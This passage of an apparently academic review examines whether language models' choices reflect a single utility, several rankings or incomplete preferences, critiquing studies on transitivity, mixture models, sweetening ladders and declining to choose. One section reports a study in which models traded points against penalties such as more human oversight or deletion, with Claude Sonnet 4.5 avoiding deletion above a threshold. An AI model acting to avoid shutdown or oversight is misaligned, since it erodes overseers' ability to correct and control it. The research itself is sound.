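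The transitivity results are stronger evidence. The test covers only sets of three portfolios in which two of the choices imply what the third should be, so a model that guessed would score 0.5. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957. The twelfth, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, contradicted the implied ranking in about one case in seven. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate its probabilities from about 25 answers to each prompt, so sampling error may account for some of these contradictions when the portfolios were close.

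A simple formula also captures most of the models' choices. In it, a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus β times its expected squared return, and a higher β means more risk aversion. Every model had a positive β. For the seven open models, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the log odds between portfolios, after Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position. This is an impressive fit for a single utility with only β and a scale factor to adjust.

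However, the setting favours such a result, because the portfolios differ in only two numbers and finance textbooks explain how to trade one off against the other. A model could apply a textbook formula to portfolios without having any similar method for comparing a kayak with a fall in global poverty.

The models' strength of preference was much less stable than their rankings. When both portfolios were identical, several models gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no economic harm, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But adding a third portfolio worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. On their scale, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, enough to turn a 75% chance of choosing one portfolio over the other into 90%. The lowest score, 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4, corresponds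 to a fifteenfold change.

Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preference stays relatively stable despite these changes in the odds. The changes are still a problem for methods that infer the *size* of a utility difference from choice frequencies, as the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models do. If an option that nobody should want can change the odds threefold, the odds depend on more than the utilities of the two portfolios. The result is not evidence for incomplete preferences, since a single ranking with noise that varies from menu to menu would also produce it.

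Training can make a single utility fit a model's choices better, at least in a domain as narrow as choosing between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller version of Llama 3.1 towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, with extra penalties for position bias, cycles and sensitivity to a third option. On portfolios outside the training data, the estimated risk aversion, β, was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The formula then explained over 99% of the variation, up from 89%. The score for independence rose from 0.920 to 0.948 with the lower target, but fell to 0.800 with the higher one.

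### Predicting other behaviour

A model gives up nothing when it names an outcome in a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would produce better work for the outcomes they had picked. The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the experiment, an essay on bike lanes could save 60 giant pandas.

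Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own fitted ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing either outcome. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share of wins for the first, leaving out ties |
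|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the model's top third | Outcome from its bottom third | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Model told that it is "world-class" | Model told that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, such as research on bioweapons | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Preferred outcomes also did not beat the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment. The effort instruction beat that prompt easily, so the models were not already writing as well as they could.

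Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce larger effects either. The tenth of pairs with the largest utility differences was a partial exception, with a win rate of 57.3%. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this to the policy domain, where models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. If so, the ranking did affect their work in that domain, though perhaps only because the low-ranked policies overlapped with what developers had trained the models to treat as harmful.

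One reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the writing when presented in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. Another reader asked for a comparison with people. The experiment lacks one, so it is unclear how much better a person would write about bike lanes with 60 pandas at stake.

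The 76.8% figure is also not a fair target for the incentives, because the effort instruction asks directly for better writing, whereas a preferred outcome only gives the model a reason to write better. The comparison shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement, but not how large an effect a genuine preference should have.

The experiment is compatible with using a single utility to describe a language model's answers to "which would you prefer?", but it is evidence against treating that utility as a goal the model pursues in its other work. The argument that advanced agents will maximise expected utility relies on the utility being such a goal, because the argument covers everything an agent does.

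Other behaviour does follow the fitted rankings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two unnamed developers. They ranked 72 possible donation recipients by asking each model which it preferred in every pair. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

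They then asked each model, in separate conversations, which of two recipients a user should donate to. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. This is a modest extension of the original test, since the model again picks one of the same two names and was told in the prompt that the decision was subjective. The refusals are more informative, because nothing in the prompt asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The models often declined to give advice, and did so more often when the recipients were ones they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

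Preferences had much weaker effects on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but by less than one percentage point. One was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, but they used only ten recipients for each model and could have missed a small effect.

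Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may push models to do a task well whoever benefits, hiding an influence of the recipient that would appear if that training were weaker. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which affect what a model says about a recipient without making it work harder for that recipient. They propose repeating the tests on models with different amounts of helpfulness training, since only the first explanation predicts that the effects would grow as that training is reduced.

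## Tests of one ordering against several

Accuracy in predicting a model's majority choices cannot settle whether its answers reflect one ranking or several, so two groups used choice frequencies and probabilities instead. Chawla and colleagues concluded that a mixture of rankings often describes a language model better than a single ranking does. Wasson and colleagues found that most of the choice patterns they collected did not fit any mixture of rankings.

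### The strong-transitivity deficit

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models that can each run on one or two graphics processors: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Two of the four tasks require judgement. In one, the model chooses the funnier of two jokes, and in the other, it chooses which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people come from the Moral Machine, a public survey about what self-driving cars should do in a crash. The other two tasks, choosing the US city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life, have correct answers. Each task has 50 items, and the researchers gave every model every pair in both orders and four wordings.

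Their first statistic measures how far the frequencies fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They rank the items by average win rate, known as the Borda count, and take every set of three in that order, A, B and C. The shortfall for the set is

max(P(A, B), P(B, C)) − P(A, C),

or zero if that is negative. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, the shortfall is 0.1. The deficit is the average over all 19,600 sets of three.

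Sampling error alone would produce some deficit, so they estimate how much to expect from an agent with one score per item. They fit a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their Borda counts. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so they don't have to assume logistic or normal errors. They then simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and check how often the simulated deficit is as large as the observed one.

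The test rejected the single-score account for nearly every model and task. When Chawla and colleagues repeated it separately for each combination of wording and presentation order, the observed deficit still exceeded the simulated one. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. Even the smallest excess was statistically significant, though it is only a fiftieth of a percentage point, so the size of the excess is more informative than the rejection.

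### What the rejection leaves standing

Chawla and colleagues say that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain their data, but their test supports only the narrower conclusion, which they also state, that no single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the data. The simulated agent has one number per item and one curve for all pairs, so the noise cannot vary between items. In the earlier example of unequal noise, where A almost always beats B but beats C only 58% of the time, each option has a single mean utility, yet the shortfall is about 0.42 if B wins more often than C across all the items. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with a separate variance for each outcome, and this test does not rule it out.

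Choice frequencies that violated moderate stochastic transitivity by more than sampling error would rule out every model with one mean utility per item and normal noise. Independent normal errors guarantee this condition even when some options are noisier than others. The proof also works for correlated errors, because the standard deviation of the difference between two errors still behaves like a distance. The controls include a statistic labelled MST, but it measures the stricter, multiplicative condition that the Bradley–Terry model imposes on odds.

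One reported example looks worse for a single utility. GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. This majority cycle violates even the weak condition. But one cycle picked from 19,600 sets of three is only an illustration, and the argument needs a count showing more such cycles than chance would produce.

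The curve assumes that if one pair of items differs more in Borda count than another, its favourite wins at least as often. Chawla and colleagues justify this in the appendix with an approximation that holds when the scores are close together, but the assumption can fail for a Bradley–Terry agent. Suppose ten of the 50 items have evenly spaced scores so close that the best beats the worst only 80% of the time, while the other forty are so far apart that each always beats the next. The best and worst of the ten then differ in Borda count by about three times as much as two neighbours among the forty, yet the better neighbour wins more often. The simulated data would misrepresent this agent, which could make rejection too easy or too hard, depending on the items.

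The test builds on work by Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, who split the results of pairwise comparisons into two parts. One part comes from differences between scores, and the other runs in cycles. For three options, let the log odds be:

- A over B: 1 + β
- B over C: 1 + β
- A over C: 2 − β

With β = 0 this is a Bradley–Terry model. The strong condition fails once β exceeds ½, but the majority choices form a cycle only when β exceeds 2. At β = 1, A beats B and B beats C 88% of the time, while A beats C 73% of the time. No single-score model with identical noise fits those figures, but the majority ranking is still transitive. Singh and Davidov therefore distinguish a cyclic component from intransitive preferences.

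Such tests also often reject the one-score model where nobody would suspect plural values. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) applied a related test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association results. It rejected the model in every season, probably because some teams match up badly against particular rivals. The teams involved in cycles also changed a lot from year to year, so the misfit was easy to detect but of little use for predicting the next season.

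### Fitting several rankings

To find out whether several rankings do better, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. For each answer, the language model behaves as if it first draws one of up to five components, where component k has probability πₖ and its own scores for all 50 items. With probability αₖ it then tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the component's scores. The chance that component k picks X over Y is

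αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(uₖ(X) − uₖ(Y)))).

If αₖ is 0.2, for example, no item can win more than 90% of the time under that component, however high its score. The predicted frequency for a pair is the average over the components, weighted by πₖ.

The effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k, summarises the result. It is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. The public's answers to the Moral Machine gave weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or about 2.6 effective components. The number depends only on the weights, so two components that differed in the position of a single item would count as much as two that disagreed about everything.

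The estimates for five of the seven models, with the average for all seven, are:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Average of all seven | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

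The fitting procedure did not converge properly for four of the 28 combinations of model and task, including OLMo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 on jokes.

Eight combinations have an effective number of 1.00. If the deficits came from mixing rankings, these eight should have much smaller ones, but their median excess deficit is 0.029, against 0.030 for the others with a reported figure. Of the six models with a figure for the half-lives task, OLMo 3 has by far the largest excess, yet it has a single component there. So the deficits often have a cause that extra rankings don't capture.

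Position bias is one possible explanation for the cycles. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.8, and whichever item comes first in the prompt gets a bonus of 1. If the prompts list each pair in alphabetical order, A beats B by 1 to 0.9, B beats C by 1.9 to 1.8, and C beats A by 1.8 to 1, so a single ranking with a constant bias produces a cycle. Averaging over both orders removes the cycle, but testing within one fixed order, as Chawla and colleagues did in these controls, does not. Their main test balances the orders but pools the four wordings.

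The component counts also come from the pooled answers, so a model with one fixed ranking for each wording would appear to have several components. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording, with both orders balanced, would show how many components remain.

### Values or confusion

The case for reading the components as values is strongest in the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4's single ranking places a higher priority on saving children and pregnant women than executives and criminals. The largest human component is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second human component reverses these priorities, placing doctors, executives and people who cross legally above children and pregnant women. The third is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking. Averaging the human answers would hide this familiar disagreement.

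Even here, the fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, not who gave which answer. The 26% weight on the second component is therefore a share of answers. It could mean that about a quarter of the public always answers according to that component, or that everyone does so about a quarter of the time. A single language model has no population of respondents to check the components against.

Gemma 3's two main components are harder to interpret. One of them favours sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. Gemma 3's overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4's, with a correlation of 0.06. Chawla and colleagues also find pairs of models, such as Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS, whose overall rankings agree while some of their components conflict. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS have different overall rankings but some similar components. If the components are real, comparing models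 by their average rankings can miss both conflicts and similarities between their components.

The factual tasks cast doubt on whether the components represent different values. City populations and half-lives yield more components on average than jokes do, although the correct answers don't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the pluralism they see in the moral dilemmas. But they draw that distinction from the subject of the questions. The statistics look the same in both cases, so a component in the moral task could also reflect confusion about particular people.

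Denver also shows that inconsistency about one city is enough to produce several "rankings". A model might rank all the other cities consistently but put Denver third 41% of the time and forty-first the rest. The fifth city would then always beat the twentieth, but each would beat Denver only 59% of the time. Denver would win about half its comparisons overall, which puts it below the other two in average win rate, so the shortfall would be 0.41. A mixture would represent this with two complete rankings of 50 cities that differ only in Denver's position. A single-utility model with a very noisy score for Denver would describe it about as well, and more briefly.

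### Held-out pairs and the limit of five

A mixture of five components has 254 free parameters, against 49 for a plain Bradley–Terry model, so it will always fit the data used to fit it more closely. Chawla and colleagues therefore test the models on pairs left out of the fitting. They divide the 1,225 pairs at random into five groups. For each group, they fit each model to all the answers from the other four, then compare its predicted frequencies for the omitted group with the real ones.

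The mixture matched or beat both the plain Bradley–Terry model and a single ranking with coin tosses in most cases. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because a mixture that had memorised noise would have predicted worse. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas. They were small or absent for city populations and jokes, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to a near-single ranking on those tasks. That doesn't match their estimates of 4.86 components for OLMo 3 on populations and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes, but there is little reason to believe in extra components where they don't improve prediction.

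The highest estimates deserve the least confidence. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be larger, or the mixture could be approximating data that another kind of model would describe better. In simulations, the method recovered the scores almost perfectly when the data came from one component. With five, it recovered the largest component well but made bigger errors on the smaller ones and underestimated the coin-toss rate. Chawla and colleagues report good recovery up to four components, although the simulations they describe used one, two, three and five. The narrow interval around DeepSeek-R1's estimate, 4.86 to 4.91, assumes that the mixture model is correct.

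All the simulated data came from mixtures, so the simulations cannot show how many components the method would find for an agent with a single mean utility and noise that varies by item. The predictive comparison also omits a model of such an agent. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item needs only about 100 parameters and would have been a much stronger baseline than the two single rankings.

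Correlated noise is another possible explanation, which Chawla and colleagues list as unresolved. If a model happens to give more weight to youth in one answer, every child's score rises together. Over many answers, this produces a continuous spread of rankings around one average rather than a few distinct rankings. A method that allows only five components might well use all of them to approximate that spread. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes statistical models for dependent comparisons as more realistic but numerically difficult. Fitting one to these data would help show whether the language models have a few distinct rankings or a single ranking that varies between answers.

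### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues ask whether any mixture could fit the models' choices, rather than choosing a particular one. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all without reasoning. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and named the morally worse one. One pair described a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike and a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats.

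The sentences are divided into six blocks, from the most severe to the least. Each block has one sentence for each of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. This gives 21 pairs per block, and Wasson and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. They read the model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" and analysed the two orders separately, which gives twelve sets of choice probabilities per model and 60 across all the models.

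They checked each set against three conditions. The first is weak stochastic transitivity: some ranking must agree with every pair at least half the time. The second raises the required rate to 90%. The third asks whether any weights on the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles would reproduce all 21 probabilities, which a computer can answer by linear programming. The number of sets that passed was:

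| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model passed any of the conditions on all twelve sets. Majority choices were transitive in 36 of 60 cases, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority choice are transitive. The mixture's failure in 47 cases is more surprising, because a mixture can use thousands of rankings.

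Some of those failures may be slight. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. Every choice agrees with one ranking at least 90% of the time, but no mixture of rankings fits, because P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) is 2.06, slightly above the maximum of 2 for any mixture. Llama 4 had a case like this. It passed the 90% condition on one set but did not pass the mixture condition on any. The manuscript has a placeholder where it should state how close a fit had to be to pass. The study reports only passes and failures, and a measure of distance from the nearest mixture would be more useful.

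Presentation order is a bigger worry. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations. For the fifth block, Gemini's ranking in one order, worst first, was physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. In the other order it was loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care. The second ranking is the reverse of the first, except that emotional care still comes just before liberty. A model that always named the first sentence would behave like this if the prompts listed the principles in a consistent sequence, and it would pass the single-ranking test both times, so position bias can produce passes as well as failures. Llama 4's rankings on the same block and Grok's on the first came equally close to an exact reversal.

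The models looked much more orderly when Wasson and colleagues averaged each one's twelve sets. Every model except Llama 4 then satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture condition, and those four all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Yet the averaged rankings for DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate sets, and GPT-5.2's matched only two of its twelve. Gemini's average fit a mixture although none of its twelve sets did. The models looked more orderly partly because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can turn failures of the mixture condition into a pass but can't turn passes into a failure. Human raters also judged the physical-care sentence more severe than the loyalty sentence in every block, so the models' agreement on first and last place may reflect the sentences as much as the principles.

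### What the two designs can rule out

The tests differ most over single-utility models with unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues cannot exclude them. Wasson and colleagues can, because any model with one mean utility per option and normal noise, however unequal or correlated, passes both the weak condition and the mixture condition. But they can also exclude the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues favour:

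| Explanation of the choices | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One score per option, identical independent noise | Rejected in nearly all cases | Rejected in at least 47 of 60 sets |
| One mean score per option, unequal or correlated normal noise | Not tested | Rejected in at least 47 of 60 sets |
| Several complete rankings, drawn at random | Often predicts better than one ranking | Rejected in 47 of 60 sets |
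| Either one score or several rankings, plus a position bias | Not tested as a separate model | Not tested |

The right-hand column treats a probability from a single prompt order as a preference. A single ranking combined with a position bias could account for many of the failures, as the example with scores of 0, 0.9 and 1.8 shows. The obvious next step is to average the probabilities from the two orders within each block, but not across blocks, and rerun the three tests. This would take no new queries because the probabilities are public.

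The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over wordings and orders, and pooling itself mixes them. The averages in the moral-principles study show that pooled choices can easily satisfy the mixture condition when the separate sets do not. The studies also used different models, questions and numbers of options, so neither refutes the other. Together they are strong evidence against one fixed ranking with uniform noise, but much weaker evidence for a small number of stable rankings.

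### Several rankings are not yet gaps

As the example of the flats showed, an agent with preferential gaps can produce the same choice frequencies as one that draws a complete ranking for each choice. Neither study includes a condition that would distinguish the two kinds of agent, so evidence for a mixture of rankings is not evidence for preferential gaps.

Treating the components as a multi-utility representation would also discard their weights. A pair would go unranked if any component ordered it differently from the rest, whether that was the 15% component of the human answers or the 59% component. Five unrelated rankings would agree on only about one pair in sixteen, leaving the rest unranked. Chawla and colleagues do not report how many pairs all of a model's components rank the same way, though they could calculate this from their fits.

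The fitted rankings also might not match an agent's separate criteria. The woman choosing a flat has two utilities, size and location, but when forced to choose, she always gives each a weight near one half. A mixture fitted to those choices would contain several rankings that compromise between size and location, but not the ranking by size alone or by location alone, because she almost never chooses by either.

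Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and may say that they are picking at random. This is the most suggestive observation for incompleteness, but their pipeline discards answers that name neither item, and the coin-toss rate αₖ accounts for the random picks. Because αₖ is the same for every pair within a component, whereas incompleteness would affect only some pairs, the analysis cannot show whether the refusals and random picks mark pairs that the models could not rank.

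## Tests that sweeten an option or let the model decline

Two changes to the forced-choice experiment could reveal a preferential gap. Researchers can gradually improve one option and see whether the model chooses it more often, or they can let the model decline to choose.

### Ladders of improving options

*Incoherent Values?*, by Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar, takes the first approach with 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome to make a ladder. The ladder for a human who is happy for ten minutes runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. The researchers kept only ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could recover exactly.

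They then asked models to choose between each rung and 30 fixed statements, one of which was about saving an alligator from death. They asked each question ten times in each order, at temperature zero. A model should choose a better rung over a given statement at least as often as a worse one, so a curve of its choices passes if it never falls from one rung to the next.

When models compared the rungs of a ladder with each other, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. Yet on average only 59.5% of their curves passed. Six models took the test both with and without reasoning before they answered:

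| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | Curves that never fall, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini beat GPT-5.4, as did Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, which scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are.

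The curve can fall even when a model's majority choices form a ranking, as when it chooses A over B 95% of the time and an improved version, A+, over B 90% of the time. But a fall too large for sampling error would be strong evidence against a single utility. Suppose a model nearly always picks A+ over A, and picks A over B 80% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity, which holds for any model with one mean utility per option and normal noise, then requires it to pick A+ over B at least 80% of the time. A ladder can therefore rule out unequal noise as the explanation, which Chawla and colleagues' test could not. Falls also count against a mixture of rankings that all put A+ above A, because any of them that puts A above B must also put A+ above B.

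An agent with preferential gaps could produce a fall without violating its preferences. If it has no preference between B and either version of A, it may pick A over B and then B over A+. But sensitivity to wording could also produce a fall in a model without gaps. In the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for the happiness ladder against the alligator falls twice. One fall is between the third rung, a long, heavily qualified sentence, and the fourth, the original, unqualified statement "A human is happy for ten minutes". The headline figures also count every fall, however small, so they do not show how many curves fell by enough to matter.

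The test also does not detect the pattern that philosophers associate with a gap. A model that chose A over B half the time on every rung would be completely insensitive to sweetening, yet it would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, at 58.0%. A flat curve near 0% or 100% may only mean that the fixed statement is much better or worse than everything on the ladder. A flat curve near 50% would be more suggestive of a gap, although a model that always named the first option would produce one too.

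The base version of GLM-4.5, which had completed only the first stage of training, scored lowest, at 10.1%. The slides present this as strong support for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas. The argument about mixtures counts against this, because a mixture of personas who all preferred A+ to A would produce a curve that never falls. The researchers also read this model's probabilities directly, which could reveal tiny dips that answers at temperature zero would hide.

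### A penalty that grows

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gradually made one option in a game worse. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise its points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each intensity 50 times on eight models, which gives 48 combinations of model and version.

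The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues classify only five combinations as coherent trade-offs and 17 as weak ones, and they found no trade-off in 26.

Those numbers are poor evidence of incomplete preferences. In 14 of the 26 cases without a trade-off, the model's choices did not vary with intensity. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty has a complete ranking, and it is doing what the prompt asked. The "weak" category also includes some large effects, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices under threat of shutdown, which ranged from 0% to 100% but counted as weak because they did not change steadily. Choices from a single noisy utility would often fail that requirement too. If the true rates at two neighbouring intensities were 60% and 50%, samples of 50 would put them in the wrong order about one time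 in eight.

Some switches were sharp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a threat of deletion up to an intensity of 4 and avoided it from 5 upwards, as an agent with one utility function might. But a model with incomplete preferences could also switch at the same intensity every time. Mikaelson and colleagues never varied the number of points offered as a reward, so we cannot tell from their game whether a slightly larger reward would move the switch.

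### Telling indecision from indifference in people

Economists have had the same difficulty with people, as Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains.

One solution uses larger menus and the looser consistency condition that Eliaz and Ok (2006) proposed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*. Suppose someone is willing to choose either A or B, and the menu is then expanded to include A+, a slightly better version of A. If she is indifferent between A and B, she should now reject both, because A+ is better than either. If she is undecided, she should reject A but may still choose B.

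This test could give misleading results on a language model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding an inferior third portfolio often changed the relative odds of choosing the other two, so a shift in B's share might not be caused by a gap in the model's preferences.

Economists have also used incomplete preferences to explain why people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, an online account of 25,920 queries to four recent models, reports the same reversal. The models chose gambles with a likely but modest prize, but put a higher price on gambles with a large but unlikely one. If a model's preferences don't rank the two gambles, it may favour one when asked to choose and the other when asked for a price. But a habit of pricing gambles by their largest prize would also explain the reversal,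 even if the model's preferences were complete.

In an experiment reported in *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay to postpone a choice. Since someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay, they concluded from the results that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this interpretation assumes being undecided is linked to wanting to keep one's options open.

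Their own experiment combines sweetening with permission to decline. People chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their colour came up. They knew the mix in only one urn, and it changed by five balls at a time over 21 choices, from all red to all black. A third answer, "I am indifferent between the two urns", left the choice to chance.

Someone with a single estimate of the unknown urn should need that answer at most once, when the known urn matches her estimate. About half the subjects used it repeatedly. When a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone used it repeatedly, so carelessness or an inability to notice small differences probably doesn't explain the result. The later version of Cettolin and Riedl's paper also rules out intransitive indifference, the alternative explanation that the example of the thousand cups of coffee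 seemed to offer.

The control suggests that these people were undecided about the probabilities rather than about how much they valued the prizes. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found otherwise. They estimated participants' preferences from their choices and paid participants according to those estimates. About 39% of participants expressed incompleteness, though in only about 3% of all comparisons. The level was similar when participants knew the probabilities, which suggests that they were undecided about how much they valued the prizes. The studies' designs differ too much to settle the disagreement.

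*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes people who departed from utility maximisation mainly by putting choices off. Their behaviour mostly fits a simple rule of choosing if one option is best and otherwise deferring. If declining marks a gap in preferences, the remaining choices should therefore be consistent with each other, which gives a useful check. Gerasimou has since combined the methods in a design that lets people pick several items if they are indifferent, or avoid choosing at a small expected cost.

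### What a sweetening test would show

A similar test could ask a language model to compare B with each of several versions of A, first in a forced choice and then with "neither is better" as a third answer. Suppose the model splits its forced choices evenly between A and B, and picks each version of A over the next worse one 90% of the time.

Under a single utility with Bradley–Terry noise, the 90% figure fixes the other forced-choice rates. Suppose also that the model declines whenever the noisy difference in utility is less than 1, on a scale where a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. The alternative is a model with a gap between B and every version of A, which tosses a coin if it has to choose and declines if it may. The two would behave as follows:

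| Comparison | Single utility: first option wins | Single utility: declines | Gap: first option wins | Gap: declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A++ and B | 99% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| A+ and B | 90% | 19% | 50% | 100% |
| A and B | 50% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| A− and B | 10% | 19% | 50% | 100% |
| A+ and A | 90% | 19% | 90% | 19% |

A model with a single utility chooses A+ over B as often as it chooses A+ over A, whereas the two rates differ widely if there is a gap in its preferences. Twenty answers to each question would usually be enough to tell 90% from 50% if they were independent draws, which answers at temperature zero are not.

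Real results would probably be less clear-cut. The woman choosing a flat has a gap between A+ and B but still picks A+ 69% of the time. Forced choices could also stay near 50% without any gap if B's utility were very noisy. Letting the model decline helps distinguish such noise from a gap, because a very noisy utility for B would seldom be close enough to A's for the model to decline. If the noise in B had a standard deviation ten times the threshold for declining, the model would decline only about 8% of the time.

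### Models with permission to decline

The main experiments that let language models decline did not also sweeten the options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values mattered more in general, and then which of two actions it would choose in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. The model had to choose in one format, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other.

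When asked about values in general, models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. This is far above the 3% that Nielsen and Rigotti found in people, but their subjects compared gambles for money. "Depends" is also a sensible answer to such an abstract question, because someone who could rank every concrete outcome might still find truthfulness more important than privacy in some cases and less important in others.

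The dilemmas describe particular situations, so declining to choose in them is more suggestive of incomplete preferences. Versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all of the dilemmas, while Llama models mostly chose an option.

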